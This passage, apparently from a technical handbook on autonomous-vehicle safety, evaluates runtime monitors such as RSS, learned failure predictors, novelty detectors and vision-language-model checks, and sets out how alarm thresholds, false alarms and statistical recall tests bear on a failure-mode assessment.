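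The collision monitors unsurprisingly scored zero, since they had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. The new monitor's 59% is probably higher than it would be for faults in general, because the monitor had rules for exactly the three kinds of fault that the researchers injected. It also received the boundaries of the restricted areas, whereas a car on a real freeway may have to recognise a closure from cones and signs, which it could fail to detect.

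The fallback controller had taken over in all 30 missions that still failed, and detection was late or absent in only nine of them. A better rule would have helped with those nine, but most of the others probably needed a better way to recover.

### Strict rules and needless braking

Engineers can make any of these monitors warn earlier by tightening its rules, but the car then brakes unnecessarily more often. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes RSS's conservatism mainly to its response time, during which the car may still accelerate, and to the weak braking it assumes. The RSS monitor in the *AutoAgent0* comparison used a response time of 1 s and assured braking of 4 m/s². In the worked example, those settings require a gap of 46 m, so the monitor would flag the car after 1.0 s. A car that normally brakes at 3 m/s² wouldn't command braking until half a second later, so the monitor would interrupt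 every ordinary stop of this kind.

Even the milder settings can interrupt a normal stop. Suppose the car is braking steadily at 3 m/s² and would stop 2 m behind the stationary vehicle. As it slows from about 25 to 13 km/h, it is closer than the RSS distance by less than 20 cm. A monitor that enforces the formula literally would make the car brake sharply, which in traffic risks a rear-end collision, even though the car was already going to stop without hitting the vehicle ahead.

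*AutoAgent0* measured the trade-off by changing the score a plan needs for approval. These are the totals for 34 routes:

| Minimum score | Collisions | Timeouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 85.3% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 82.4% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

The strictest setting eliminated collisions but left the car stranded on about a third of the routes. A stranded car isn't always safe, particularly if it stops in a live lane. The best setting is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the sample is small. Moving from 0.43 to 0.45 made the rule stricter but added three collisions, probably by chance.

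A graded response avoids some of the needless hard braking. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a fuzzy safety model based on UN Regulation No. 157. The model calculates a danger value that rises from 0 to 1 as the gap shrinks, instead of switching from safe to unsafe at one distance. With the model's parameters, including a reaction time of 0.75 s and comfortable braking of 4 m/s², the value in the worked example would start to rise at a gap of about 38.5 m. The car would reach that gap 1.5 s after the 60 m mark and 0.7 s before the RSS warning, which leaves time to brake gently first.

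The fuzzy model also checks the other vehicle's sideways position and brakes only if all four of its lateral conditions hold. This prevents the car from braking for traffic that is safely in the next lane. But if perception places the stationary vehicle one lane too far to the left, the model won't brake for it, even though the detector has found it and the distance is correct.

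## Predicting failure from the vehicle's own signals

Rules detect only the dangers they were written to cover. A learned monitor is a statistical model, usually a small neural network, that developers train on driving data to recognise signs of trouble. Its inputs can include the camera image, the driving model's uncertainty estimate, the driving model's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output), or the planned path and the car's motion. Developers also have to decide what counts as a failure in the training data. Depending on that choice, a warning may mean that a collision is likely or only that a human would have driven a little faster, even if the monitor's accuracy is the same.

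### Learning from past failures

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) tested an early version of this idea on a drone. In *Introspective Perception*, they trained a network to predict from camera images when the drone's vision system would misjudge which flight paths were clear. They called this ability introspection. When the failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone interrupted its plan and moved without turning for a few seconds to get better images. Because the network learned from the vision system's actual mistakes, it could flag difficult familiar scenes as well as unfamiliar ones.

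Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) applied the idea to cars in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. They divided about 150,000 recorded sequences from Swiss roads into three equal parts. They trained a driving model on the first part and a failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. The predictor needed its own data because a model makes unrealistically few mistakes on the drives it learned from. The predictor had to warn if the model's steering or speed would differ too much from the human driver's at any time in the next 2 s.

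The value of failure prediction depended heavily on how failure was defined. Hecker and colleagues gave the riskiest 10% of driving to a human and compared the result with handovers at regular intervals. By their measure, safety improved by 53% when a failure meant an error of at least 10° in steering or 5 km/h in speed, but by only 7% with limits of 5° and 2 km/h. Many of the failures happened at junctions, partly because the driving model did not receive the route and could not predict which way the driver would turn. Choosing a different turn from the driver counted as a failure even though it was not a hazardous decision.

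Disengagements, the moments when control returns to a human, can signal real trouble. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used three months of records from BMW test cars to predict disengagements up to 7 s ahead with more than 80% accuracy. Its network used only the car's state, such as its speed and steering, and the number of detected objects. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, by the same group, trained a network on the paths the car had planned before more than 2,600 disengagements. This network improved on earlier predictors by a little over 3%.

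The group's *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) averages the failure probabilities from two networks. One uses camera images to recognise difficult places, such as crowded junctions, several seconds ahead. The other uses the car's state to detect sudden braking or swerving just before the disengagement. On 14 hours of BMW driving, the combination reached more than 85% accuracy 7 s ahead, with false alarms on 20% of the sequences that ended without trouble.

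At 50 km/h, a car covers 97 m in 7 s. In the worked example, a warning 7 s ahead would come well before the 60 m mark, before the car has made the wrong decision. The predictor could recognise heavy rain or a busy street where test drivers had often taken over, but if the stationary vehicle is on a quiet, dry road, there may be nothing to recognise. TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* acknowledges that the system can predict only the kinds of situation it has encountered before.

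Disengagement records also mix two kinds of event. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calls a disengagement passive if the car detects the problem itself and active if only the driver notices. Only active disengagements can be silent failures. A predictor trained on both kinds may do well largely by anticipating alarms the car would have raised anyway. If neither the car nor the driver notices a wrong decision, it appears in the training data as successful driving.

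### Unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector can be trained without examples of failure. SelfOracle, a common baseline, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each camera image and reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns only from ordinary driving, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

In the worked example, heavy rain would change the whole image and could raise the error. An unusual trailer probably would not raise it, at least at first, because a vehicle 1.8 m wide fills less than 2° of the camera's view at 60 m. If the obstacle is an ordinary van in dry weather, the image looks like thousands of others, so the detector gives no warning even if carrying on is the wrong decision.

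Researchers usually report the quality of such scores as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random frame in which the system failed has a higher score than a random frame in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing monitors, but it does not measure how early a warning comes.

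In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether novelty in the internal activations of VAD, an end-to-end planner, predicts planning failures. They modelled which activations were common on the training drives and scored each new frame by how improbable its activations were. A failure was a plan that strayed more than 2 m on average from the human driver's path, or that hit another road user when the human's path did not. Novelty was almost useless as a predictor, with an AUROC of 0.500 for the camera features and 0.526 for the bird's-eye-view features, where 0.5 is chance.

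The same method worked better on LaneSegNet, a model that maps lanes from camera images, where novelty predicted large errors in lane position with an AUROC of up to 0.729. Unusual input can make perception less accurate, but many planning errors probably happen in scenes that look normal. In an FMEA, novelty detection might therefore deserve some credit in the row for the missed vehicle but hardly any in the row for the wrong prediction.

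Even a perfect AUROC can be misleading. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained an anomaly detector to separate images of clean roads from images of damaged ones and got an AUROC of about 1. They attribute this mainly to the fact that the two sets of images came from different places and cameras.

SelfOracle did poorly in a comparison in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026). One version flagged three of nine unsafe plans and raised false alarms on 16 of 91 safe ones. Another version flagged none of the unsafe plans. Some of the first version's detections may have been triggered by flawed images, which the simulator renders when the car leaves the originally recorded path.

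### Stated uncertainty

Many networks give a probability with each output. Developers can also estimate uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, and measuring how much the results vary. Hecker and colleagues found that their trained predictor prevented considerably more failures than dropout uncertainty did for the same amount of manual driving.

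Uncertainty would help in the worked example if the object detector gave the stationary vehicle a probability of 40% and discarded it for falling below a limit of 50%. A monitor with access to the discarded detections could then slow the car. But the monitor would have nothing to flag if the detector gave the vehicle a probability near zero, or if the prediction software gave a 97% probability that the vehicle would drive off. Neural networks can assign high probabilities to wrong answers, and a novelty detector gives no warning of this when the scene looks familiar.

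High uncertainty is also often harmless. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, its planner may give both paths similar scores. The uncertainty monitor may have had a low success rate in the AutoAgent0 comparison partly because the car slowed needlessly in such cases.

### Internal activations, planned path and motion

A driving model's activations could in principle contain information that its output lacks. For example, a stationary vehicle may affect the activations too weakly to produce a detection. To look for such information, developers freeze the model and train a small network, called a probe, to predict failures from the activations.

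Advani and colleagues tested whether this access to the inside of the model is worth having. They trained one probe on VAD's internal planning representation, a list of 512 numbers. A second monitor used the planned path, the car's motion and the navigation command, such as "turn left", which together make up only 24 numbers. A third used everything. The table gives AUROC on recorded drives for five definitions of failure:

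| What counts as a failure | Internal representation | Path, motion and command | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan more than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to the side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading differs by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touches the road boundary where the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

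The simple monitor was better or about equal in every row, and adding the internal representation never produced a statistically clear improvement. The results for LaneSegNet were similar, at 0.780 for activations and 0.825 for the model's own output. A developer who reports that activations predict failures therefore still has to show that they improve predictions made from data that are easier to get.

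The 0.924 is much weaker evidence that the simple monitor detects danger. The first three rows measure disagreement with a human driver, and much of that disagreement concerns speed or timing. After 3 s, 79% of the plans were more than 1 m ahead of or behind the human's position, but only about 32% were more than 1 m to the side. A plan that brakes earlier than the human did can count as a failure even if it is safer. The monitor also has an advantage because it reads the planned path, which is used to calculate the label.

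The figures for heading are high because heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the navigation command alone reached 0.795. Among sharply curved paths, where a useful monitor would have to separate good turns from bad ones, every monitor performed close to chance.

The labels in the last two rows relate more closely to safety because they depend on obstacles and road edges, which the simple monitor does not receive. Both monitors scored only about 0.70 on clearance to other road users. In the worked example, the simple monitor would receive a straight path, a steady 50 km/h and a command to go straight on, as it would on an empty road. It would therefore have no basis for a warning, whether perception missed the vehicle or the prediction was wrong.

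The audit covered two models and used deliberately simple probes, so it doesn't rule out using activations to catch such cases. A more elaborate monitor might extract more information from them. The drives were also recordings, so other road users did not react to VAD's plans, and a small clearance did not necessarily mean a crash would have followed.

### Combining signals from every module

*EvoEye* trains its monitor on collisions instead of disagreements, to predict whether the car will collide within 3 s. It runs Baidu's Apollo driving system in the CARLA simulator. Apollo's own perception software processes the simulated sensor data, so perception errors occur as they would in real use.

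Separate small networks process the detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned path and the control commands. Another network combines the results from the last ten frames, roughly half a second, into a risk score from 0 to 1. The whole monitor has about 35,000 parameters and runs in 6.3 ms on an ordinary processor, so it hardly reduces the time left for braking.

The test used two situations: a highway where other vehicles cut in, and an intersection without protected turns. The baselines were time to collision, RSS and SelfOracle. In the table, recall is the share of frames from the last 3 s before a collision that the monitor flagged, at two target false positive rates:

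| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| EvoEye's monitor, before the blind-spot search | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |

The highway results also show that a monitor can have a good AUROC and still miss most dangerous frames. EvoEye's monitor had an AUROC of 0.872 there, but at the stricter setting it flagged fewer than one in five dangerous frames.

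A monitor can prevent a collision without flagging every frame. At the 5% setting, EvoEye's monitor gave at least one warning before 81% of the highway collisions, and SelfOracle did so before 97%. But when a warning required ten positive frames in a row, EvoEye's monitor warned before 35% of the collisions and SelfOracle before only 12%. SelfOracle's alarms were apparently brief and scattered, so a system that ignores isolated alarms would discard most of them.

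With three consecutive frames required, EvoEye's average lead time was 2.31 s on the highway and 2.48 s at the intersection. SelfOracle averaged 1.10 and 1.67 s, and time to collision 1.22 and 1.31 s. The car in the worked example needs 1.5 s on a dry road, so EvoEye's average warning would come early enough. But these averages leave out the collisions a monitor missed. They also don't show how many warnings came less than 1.5 s ahead, which a team would need to know for the monitoring rating.

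Most of the useful information came from perception and prediction. A version that used only the predicted paths was almost as good as the full monitor at the 5% setting, while one that used only planning and control was clearly worse. This limits the monitor in the worked example. If Apollo's perception missed the stationary vehicle completely, all four inputs would look normal for an empty road, and the monitor would have no basis for a warning. The monitor could help if the detection flickered, or if perception found the vehicle but the prediction was wrong, provided the training data included similar approaches.

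*EvoEye* also searches for scenarios where the monitor judges risk poorly. The search starts from an earlier simulation and measures how far the monitor's risk scores were from the correct labels. It then either makes small changes to that scenario or picks a new one at random. Small changes are more likely where errors are large or uneven and few similar scenarios have been run. After every ten simulations, the system retrains the monitor on all the data so far.

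The search ran for five rounds. For comparison, the monitor also trained on random scenarios and on scenarios from AVFuzzer, a program that looks for collisions whether or not the monitor predicts them. These are the recall figures at the 5% setting, with "hard" cases being collisions that the original monitor missed at the 1% setting:

| Additional training | Highway, all | Highway, hard | Intersection, all | Intersection, hard |
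|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 25.3% | 76.3% | 35.0% |
| Random scenarios | 51.2% | 28.5% | 74.5% | 41.1% |
| Search for collisions | 47.0% | 31.1% | 76.8% | 44.2% |
| Search for blind spots | 53.9% | 39.8% | 77.6% | 47.4% |

The original monitor's failures defined the hard cases, so any retraining should bring some improvement on them. Comparing the blind-spot search with random scenarios is fairer, and the search still comes out 11 and 6 percentage points ahead. But the retrained monitor missed more than half of the dangerous frames in both hard sets.

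The search can find only blind spots that its settings can produce. On the highway, it could vary 20 settings for the vehicles' positions, speeds, cut-ins and braking, but none for their appearance. It would therefore never test an unusually shaped trailer. The test scenarios also came from the same two situations as the training data, so the results don't show how the monitor would perform in other situations.

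### Monitors that use vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Because developers train it on a very wide range of material, it may recognise an object that the car's detector wasn't trained on. If it gets images directly from the camera, it also doesn't depend on the car's scene model, so it could catch the missed vehicle as well as the wrong prediction.

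Runwal and colleagues propose running such a model once or twice a second beside the driving system. They showed it five-second windows from British hazard perception tests and asked whether the scene was normal. It flagged 77% of the hazards, but also 47% of the normal windows. Each answer took about 0.5 s on a powerful desktop graphics card. With one check a second, the first answer in the worked example would come no later than 1.5 s after the 60 m mark, before the 2.8 s deadline.

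NF4, a compression method tested to speed up the model further, shortened each answer by only 0.05 s but reduced recall on video to 10.6%, although it had done well on still images. A team that compresses a monitor to fit the car's computer therefore has to remeasure its recall on the kind of input the monitor will receive. Runwal and colleagues set a recall target of at least 90% and advise against using the monitor as the only safety layer until it reaches that target. Their monitor evaluates the scene, not the car's decision, so it may raise an alarm when the car is already braking correctly.

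Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) check the vehicle's planned path in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They draw the path on the camera image and ask a vision-language model whether following it for 2.5 s would be safe. When asked directly, two such models flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the plans that led to a collision in simulation.

Marques and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations from just before it answered. They used labelled examples to set a threshold meant to catch 90% of unsafe plans, giving more weight to examples that resembled the current scene. This procedure, called conformal prediction, raised detection to 89.6% and 88.4%, but it also raised false alarms to 51.8% and 44.5% of safe frames, far too many for automatic braking.

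The statistical guarantee behind the 90% also requires new scenes to come from the same population as the examples. The test scenarios were new, but they belonged to the same three families: hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls. The monitor could still confidently label a familiar-looking scene safe when it contains a new kind of danger. The activations held information that the models' direct answers did not. This does not necessarily contradict the audit of VAD, because Marques and colleagues did not compare their monitor with one that used only the planned path and the car's speed. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the activations were necessary.

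Another approach compares what the car did with what it should have done. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, show a model the video up to 2.5 s before the end of a clip and ask whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. A second step compares the answer with the car's actual motion. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor flagged 77% of the wrong actions and 12% of the correct ones.

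It was much better at detecting needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard. In a version of the test with hand-marked decision times, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, the type of failure in the worked example. The comparison rule also treats "continue" and "slow down" as compatible, so if the model's answer is "slow down", the monitor accepts a car that continues at full speed.

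The median delay in that version was 46.9 s, during which the car in the worked example would travel about 650 m. With that delay, the method could not prevent the collision, though it could still be used to review recorded drives. Adejumo and colleagues tested it offline and don't present it as ready for use in a moving car.

Some driving models write a short explanation with each planned path, and Yu and colleagues check whether the two agree. For instance, a path that turns left into the kerb when the explanation is "change lane left" triggers an alarm. They tested the check on Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, with four language models as judges. When given the path's position relative to the lane, each judge flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans. The judges' false alarms ranged from 18 to 38 on the 91 safe plans.

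Two of the judges that wrote out their reasoning took a median of 3.75 s and 30.5 s. Jev 1.14, which returns only probabilities, took 0.1 s but raised the most false alarms. In the worked example, 0.1 s is fast enough if the explanation is "stop for the vehicle ahead" but the path continues at 50 km/h. If the model missed the vehicle and the explanation is "keep speed because the lane is clear", the path and explanation agree, so the monitor has no mismatch to flag. The path and explanation also agreed in the other two unsafe plans in the test. Yu and colleagues had also removed the third of explanations that human reviewers judged unreliable, mostly because they did not match the scene, and a moving car could not rely on this manual filtering.

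## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring what is missed

Most learned monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the car reacts. A lower threshold catches more unsafe moments but also interrupts more safe ones. Researchers often compare monitors at a false positive rate of 5%. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe frames raises 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. At 1%, it still raises 360 an hour.

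### How many alarms are true

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common danger is. If u is the share of frames that are unsafe, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

share of true alarms = ru / (ru + f(1 − u))

Suppose one frame in a million is unsafe, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 5%. A million frames, or about 28 hours of driving, produce on average 0.9 true alarms and 50,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 56,000 is true. Perfect recall would only improve this to one in 50,000. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, or one false alarm in 31 hours.

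Unsafe situations are far more common in test sets than on ordinary roads. In *EvoEye*, 2.7% of the highway frames and 8.7% of the intersection frames were unsafe. At the 5% setting, 20% of the flagged highway frames and 56% of the flagged intersection frames were unsafe. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor to predict whether a planned path would lead to a collision. In a simulator where half of the samples were collisions, 95% of the monitor's alarms were correct at a threshold that caught half of the collisions. On recorded real drives, between 46.5% and 63.1% of its alarms were correct, depending on the planner.

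The 95% implies a false positive rate of about 2.7%. If only one sample in a thousand were unsafe, with the same recall and false positive rate, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be true. In the simulator, one planner's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% when the monitor triggered braking to a standstill. But every simulated scenario was safety-critical, so the test could not measure how often the car would stop unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

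A monitor's test score can also be too high if its inputs include the event it is supposed to predict. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,793 moments when drivers took control back from a driver-assistance system. Their models recognised the start of a takeover largely from the driver's own inputs. When the researchers withheld those inputs and ended each recording before the takeover began, every model scored close to the base rate, roughly what guessing would achieve. Although takeovers are not collisions, the same check applies to any monitor whose inputs might include somebody else's reaction to the danger.

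### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A common remedy is to react only after three alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000, which would leave about 4.5 false alarms an hour.

The rule delays each warning by 0.2 s. In the worked example, the deadline for a useful warning is 2.8 s, so the first of the three alarms must come by 2.6 s. The delay matters little if the monitor detects the danger early, but if the first alarm comes at the deadline, the car hits the stationary vehicle at about 22 km/h. At 80 km/h on a dry road, the deadline is 0.6 s, and the delay takes up a third of the available time.

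Errors in successive frames are correlated, however. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame usually looks like one in the next, so false alarms come in runs and the rule fails to remove many of them. The monitor in *LSRE* (2025) wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames in 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, and a filter over time reduced this to 0.98%. If the errors had been independent, a three-in-a-row rule would have reduced it to about 0.06%. The comparison is rough because *LSRE* used hysteresis, in which an alarm starts at one threshold and ends only at a lower one.

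Misses also come in runs, and a stricter filter turns some late or patchy detections into complete misses, as happened when EvoEye's monitor required ten positive frames. The developer has to measure recall again after adding the filter.

False alarms are better counted as events per hour of ordinary driving than as flagged frames, because one shadow can trigger twenty flagged frames but only one needless stop. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), which tests a monitor for conflicts with other road users, counts them by event. The first version of the monitor raised nine false alarms in 5.86 minutes of uneventful driving. A version that could abstain from judging raised two. Adding hysteresis left the count at two but kept the warning on for longer.

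Two alarms in 5.86 minutes is about 20 an hour, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be between 2.5 and 74. To claim fewer than one false alarm an hour with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least three hours without any. To claim fewer than one in 1,000 hours, it needs at least 3,000 hours without any.

### What needless braking costs

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the car does after each one. The best evidence on harm comes from NHTSA's investigations. For *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the agency examined 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software braked hard, and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, contributed to four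 collisions, three of them with injuries. In one incident, according to Zoox, a road user came up quickly from behind and moved across the lane, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. The braking itself created a risk of collision.

Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking show a similar risk. NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to needless emergency braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system, so some of the activations may have been justified. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists three crashes and eight injuries among about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports.

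Tesla's "phantom braking" is the main counterexample. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers about 25,900 reports of cars slowing for no visible reason, typically by 10–20 mph over 1–3 s. The agency identified no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, though it did not rule out a defect. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a complete stop. A robotaxi has nobody to press the accelerator, so the Tesla reports are only weak evidence that its needless braking is harmless.

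Cruise's figures of ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events, or about one in 760, allow a rough estimate of where the threshold should lie. If, as before, one frame in a million is unsafe and each collision is preceded by 3 s of unsafe frames, a car without a monitor would have a collision about every 830 hours. In that time, a monitor with 4.5 false alarms an hour would raise about 3,750 false alarms. If the car braked hard after each one, it would contribute to about five crashes for every collision the monitor could prevent. At a little under one false alarm an hour, the braking would contribute to as many crashes as the monitor could prevent.

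This calculation is only illustrative. NHTSA counted all of Cruise's hard braking, whether or not it was appropriate, so the risk per needless stop may be higher than one in 760. The crashes also differ in severity, and it is reasonable to accept a slow rear-end impact to avoid a fatal one. Still, the calculation shows why the threshold should depend on the response. A developer can use a low threshold for easing off the accelerator and a much higher one for full braking.

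### How many cases it takes to show few misses

False alarms show up in ordinary driving, but measuring misses requires hazardous cases. A developer that sees no misses in 299 independent hazardous cases can claim at least 99% recall with 95% confidence. A monitor with 99% recall would have just under a 5% chance of catching all 299 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495), and one with lower recall would have an even smaller chance.

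| Recall to be shown | Cases needed with no miss | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Good monitors often fail this test. A monitor with a true recall of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. If the developer then adds cases until the monitor passes, the stated confidence will be too high, so the developer should fix the number of cases and the permitted misses in advance.

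Independent cases are separate encounters, not separate frames. A 30 s recording at ten frames a second contains 300 frames, but if the monitor can't recognise a trailer in the first frame, it will probably miss it in most of the others. Ten approaches to the same trailer in the same rain also provide much less evidence than ten independent cases. The developer can't reuse cases on which it tuned the monitor or chose the threshold, and a software update that affects the monitor's inputs requires a new test.

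Late warnings count as misses here too, so in the worked example the filtered alarm has to arrive by 2.8 s.

### Why the mix of cases matters

A monitor's measured recall applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the vehicles that the main system misses in dry weather and 50% of those it misses in heavy rain. If heavy rain makes up 2% of the test cases, the measured recall is 98%. If it makes up 20% of the dangerous encounters on the road, the real recall is 89%. Real recall depends on rain's share of dangerous encounters, which can be much larger than its share of driving time because rain also makes the main system fail more often.

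Collecting hundreds of real encounters in the right proportions would be slow and dangerous, so developers use simulation. In an early study, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI, on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. To make the proportions realistic, they based the scenarios on a statistical model of how people drive and how likely each kind of weather is. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision dropped below 0.1 s.

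Running random traffic until enough failures appear would take too long. Norden and colleagues instead ran a first batch, discarded the safest runs and replaced them with copies of the more dangerous ones. They then varied the copies in keeping with the likelihoods in the traffic model, and repeated the process until the runs reached the failure threshold. The probability of failure is the product of the shares of runs that pass each stage. If one run in ten passes each of four stages, the probability is one in 10,000.

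OpenPilot's estimated failure rate was roughly one per 1,250 miles. Training a second model on the failures to generate more of them reduced the number of simulations needed to about a hundredth of what random sampling would require for the same statistical confidence. The search also found a cause of failure that testing the parts separately would have missed. In direct sunlight, the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated into the car.

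The estimated failure rate depends on the traffic model. If simulated drivers cut in less sharply than real ones, the estimate will be too low, and running more simulations will reduce its random error but not this bias.

### Searching for failures

Other searches ignore likelihood and look for as many failures as possible. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, which starts from simulated drives without a collision. It uses the recorded positions and movements to find moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path. It then cuts a 6 or 10 s clip around each of the riskiest moments, changes the nearest road user's model or steering, and runs the new versions.

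With 10 s clips and up to four moments per drive, Foresee found an average of 122 collisions across two driving systems. Choosing the moments with SelfOracle, the novelty detector, led to 88, and choosing them at random led to 53. Foresee found 38% more collisions than SelfOracle and 129% more than random selection, and by Naziri and Stocco's measure it was 1.42 and 2.49 times as fast, respectively. Its advantage over SelfOracle was 21% on one system and 44% on the other.

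Foresee still missed most of the collisions that an exhaustive search found. Using 10 s clips, Naziri and Stocco tried every second of every drive with one driving system and found 233 collisions. Foresee found 94 of them, or 40%, in about a tenth of the computing time. With 6 s clips, it found 27%. A developer therefore can't conclude that no collisions remain just because a search has stopped finding new ones.

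These collisions are failures of the driving system. To find a monitor's misses, a developer has to run the monitor during each collision and check whether it warned in time, or search for the monitor's own errors, as *EvoEye* does. The cases help repair the monitor, but the share it misses is not its miss rate on the road, because the search deliberately picks unusual situations. If the search makes oddly shaped trailers 50 times as common as they are in traffic, each of those cases should be given a weight of one fiftieth in the estimate. Foresee doesn't provide these weights, so the developer needs a separate set of cases in realistic proportions for the 299-case test.

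### How far simulated results carry over

Simulated results can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The simulator Norden and colleagues used did not model radar, which most cars with OpenPilot had, so some of the simulated crashes might not have happened on the road. Simulated camera images may also be cleaner than real ones, which would make a monitor look better than it is. *EvoEye* acknowledges that its monitor still needs validation on real driving data.

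Norden and colleagues regard road testing as the standard for confirming simulated results. To check simulated cases of a missed stationary vehicle, a developer could repeat a sample of them on a closed track with a soft dummy vehicle. If simulation gives 99% recall and the monitor misses five of 60 track cases, the simulation is almost certainly too optimistic for those cases. If the monitor misses none, the track results alone support only a recall of at least 95%, but they make the simulated figure more credible.

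### When two monitors miss the same thing

Developers often add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each monitor misses 10% of hazards and their misses are independent, 1% of hazards get past both. But if a fifth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain on a camera they both use, both miss those 2% of hazards plus another 0.64% (0.08 × 0.08) by chance, for a total of about 2.6%. If half of the misses are shared, the total is more than 5%.

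Developers may be tempted to assume that two monitors miss hazards independently, because this saves so much testing. A developer can show 90% recall for each monitor with 29 cases, then multiply the miss rates to infer 99% recall for the pair. Showing 99% directly takes 299 cases with both monitors running.

The second monitor also adds false alarms if the car reacts when either one warns. Two independent monitors, each with a 5% false positive rate, together flag 9.75% of safe frames. If the car reacts only when both warn, that rate drops to 0.25%, but the car then ignores every hazard that either monitor misses. If a fifth of the misses are shared, that is about 17% of hazards, which is worse than with one monitor alone.

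### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for the following before accepting a better detection rating (D) or monitoring rating (M):

| Evidence | Rating | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the test suite on software known to miss stationary vehicles | D | A finished suite that has not yet exposed a known weakness |
| Misses in a number of independent cases fixed in advance, none of them used for tuning | M | Recall per frame |
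| Share of hazards with a warning before the deadline, using the final threshold and filter | M | An average lead time |
| False alarms per hour of ordinary driving, the hours driven and the car's response to each alarm | M | A false positive rate on a test set full of collisions |
| Results by weather, speed and type of obstacle, with the expected frequency of each | D and M | One overall percentage |
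| A sample of the simulated cases repeated with real sensors | D and M | Simulation alone |
| Hazards that all monitors missed together | M | Separate miss rates multiplied together |

The handbook gives no rule for converting these results into a score. A developer who measures 90% recall could argue that this satisfies the "very many" operating conditions required for a monitoring rating of 5. The assessor and developer should agree on the required recall and the tolerable number of false alarms for each FMEA row before either sees the results.

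## Relying on people to notice the error

Developers often rely on a person to notice errors that the software does not detect. In a car with driver assistance this is the driver, in a test vehicle it is a paid safety driver, and in a robotaxi it may be a remote assistant who can view the car's camera images. People respond quickly to an alarm but are much less reliable at noticing a wrong decision when the car gives no warning.

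### Reacting to an alert

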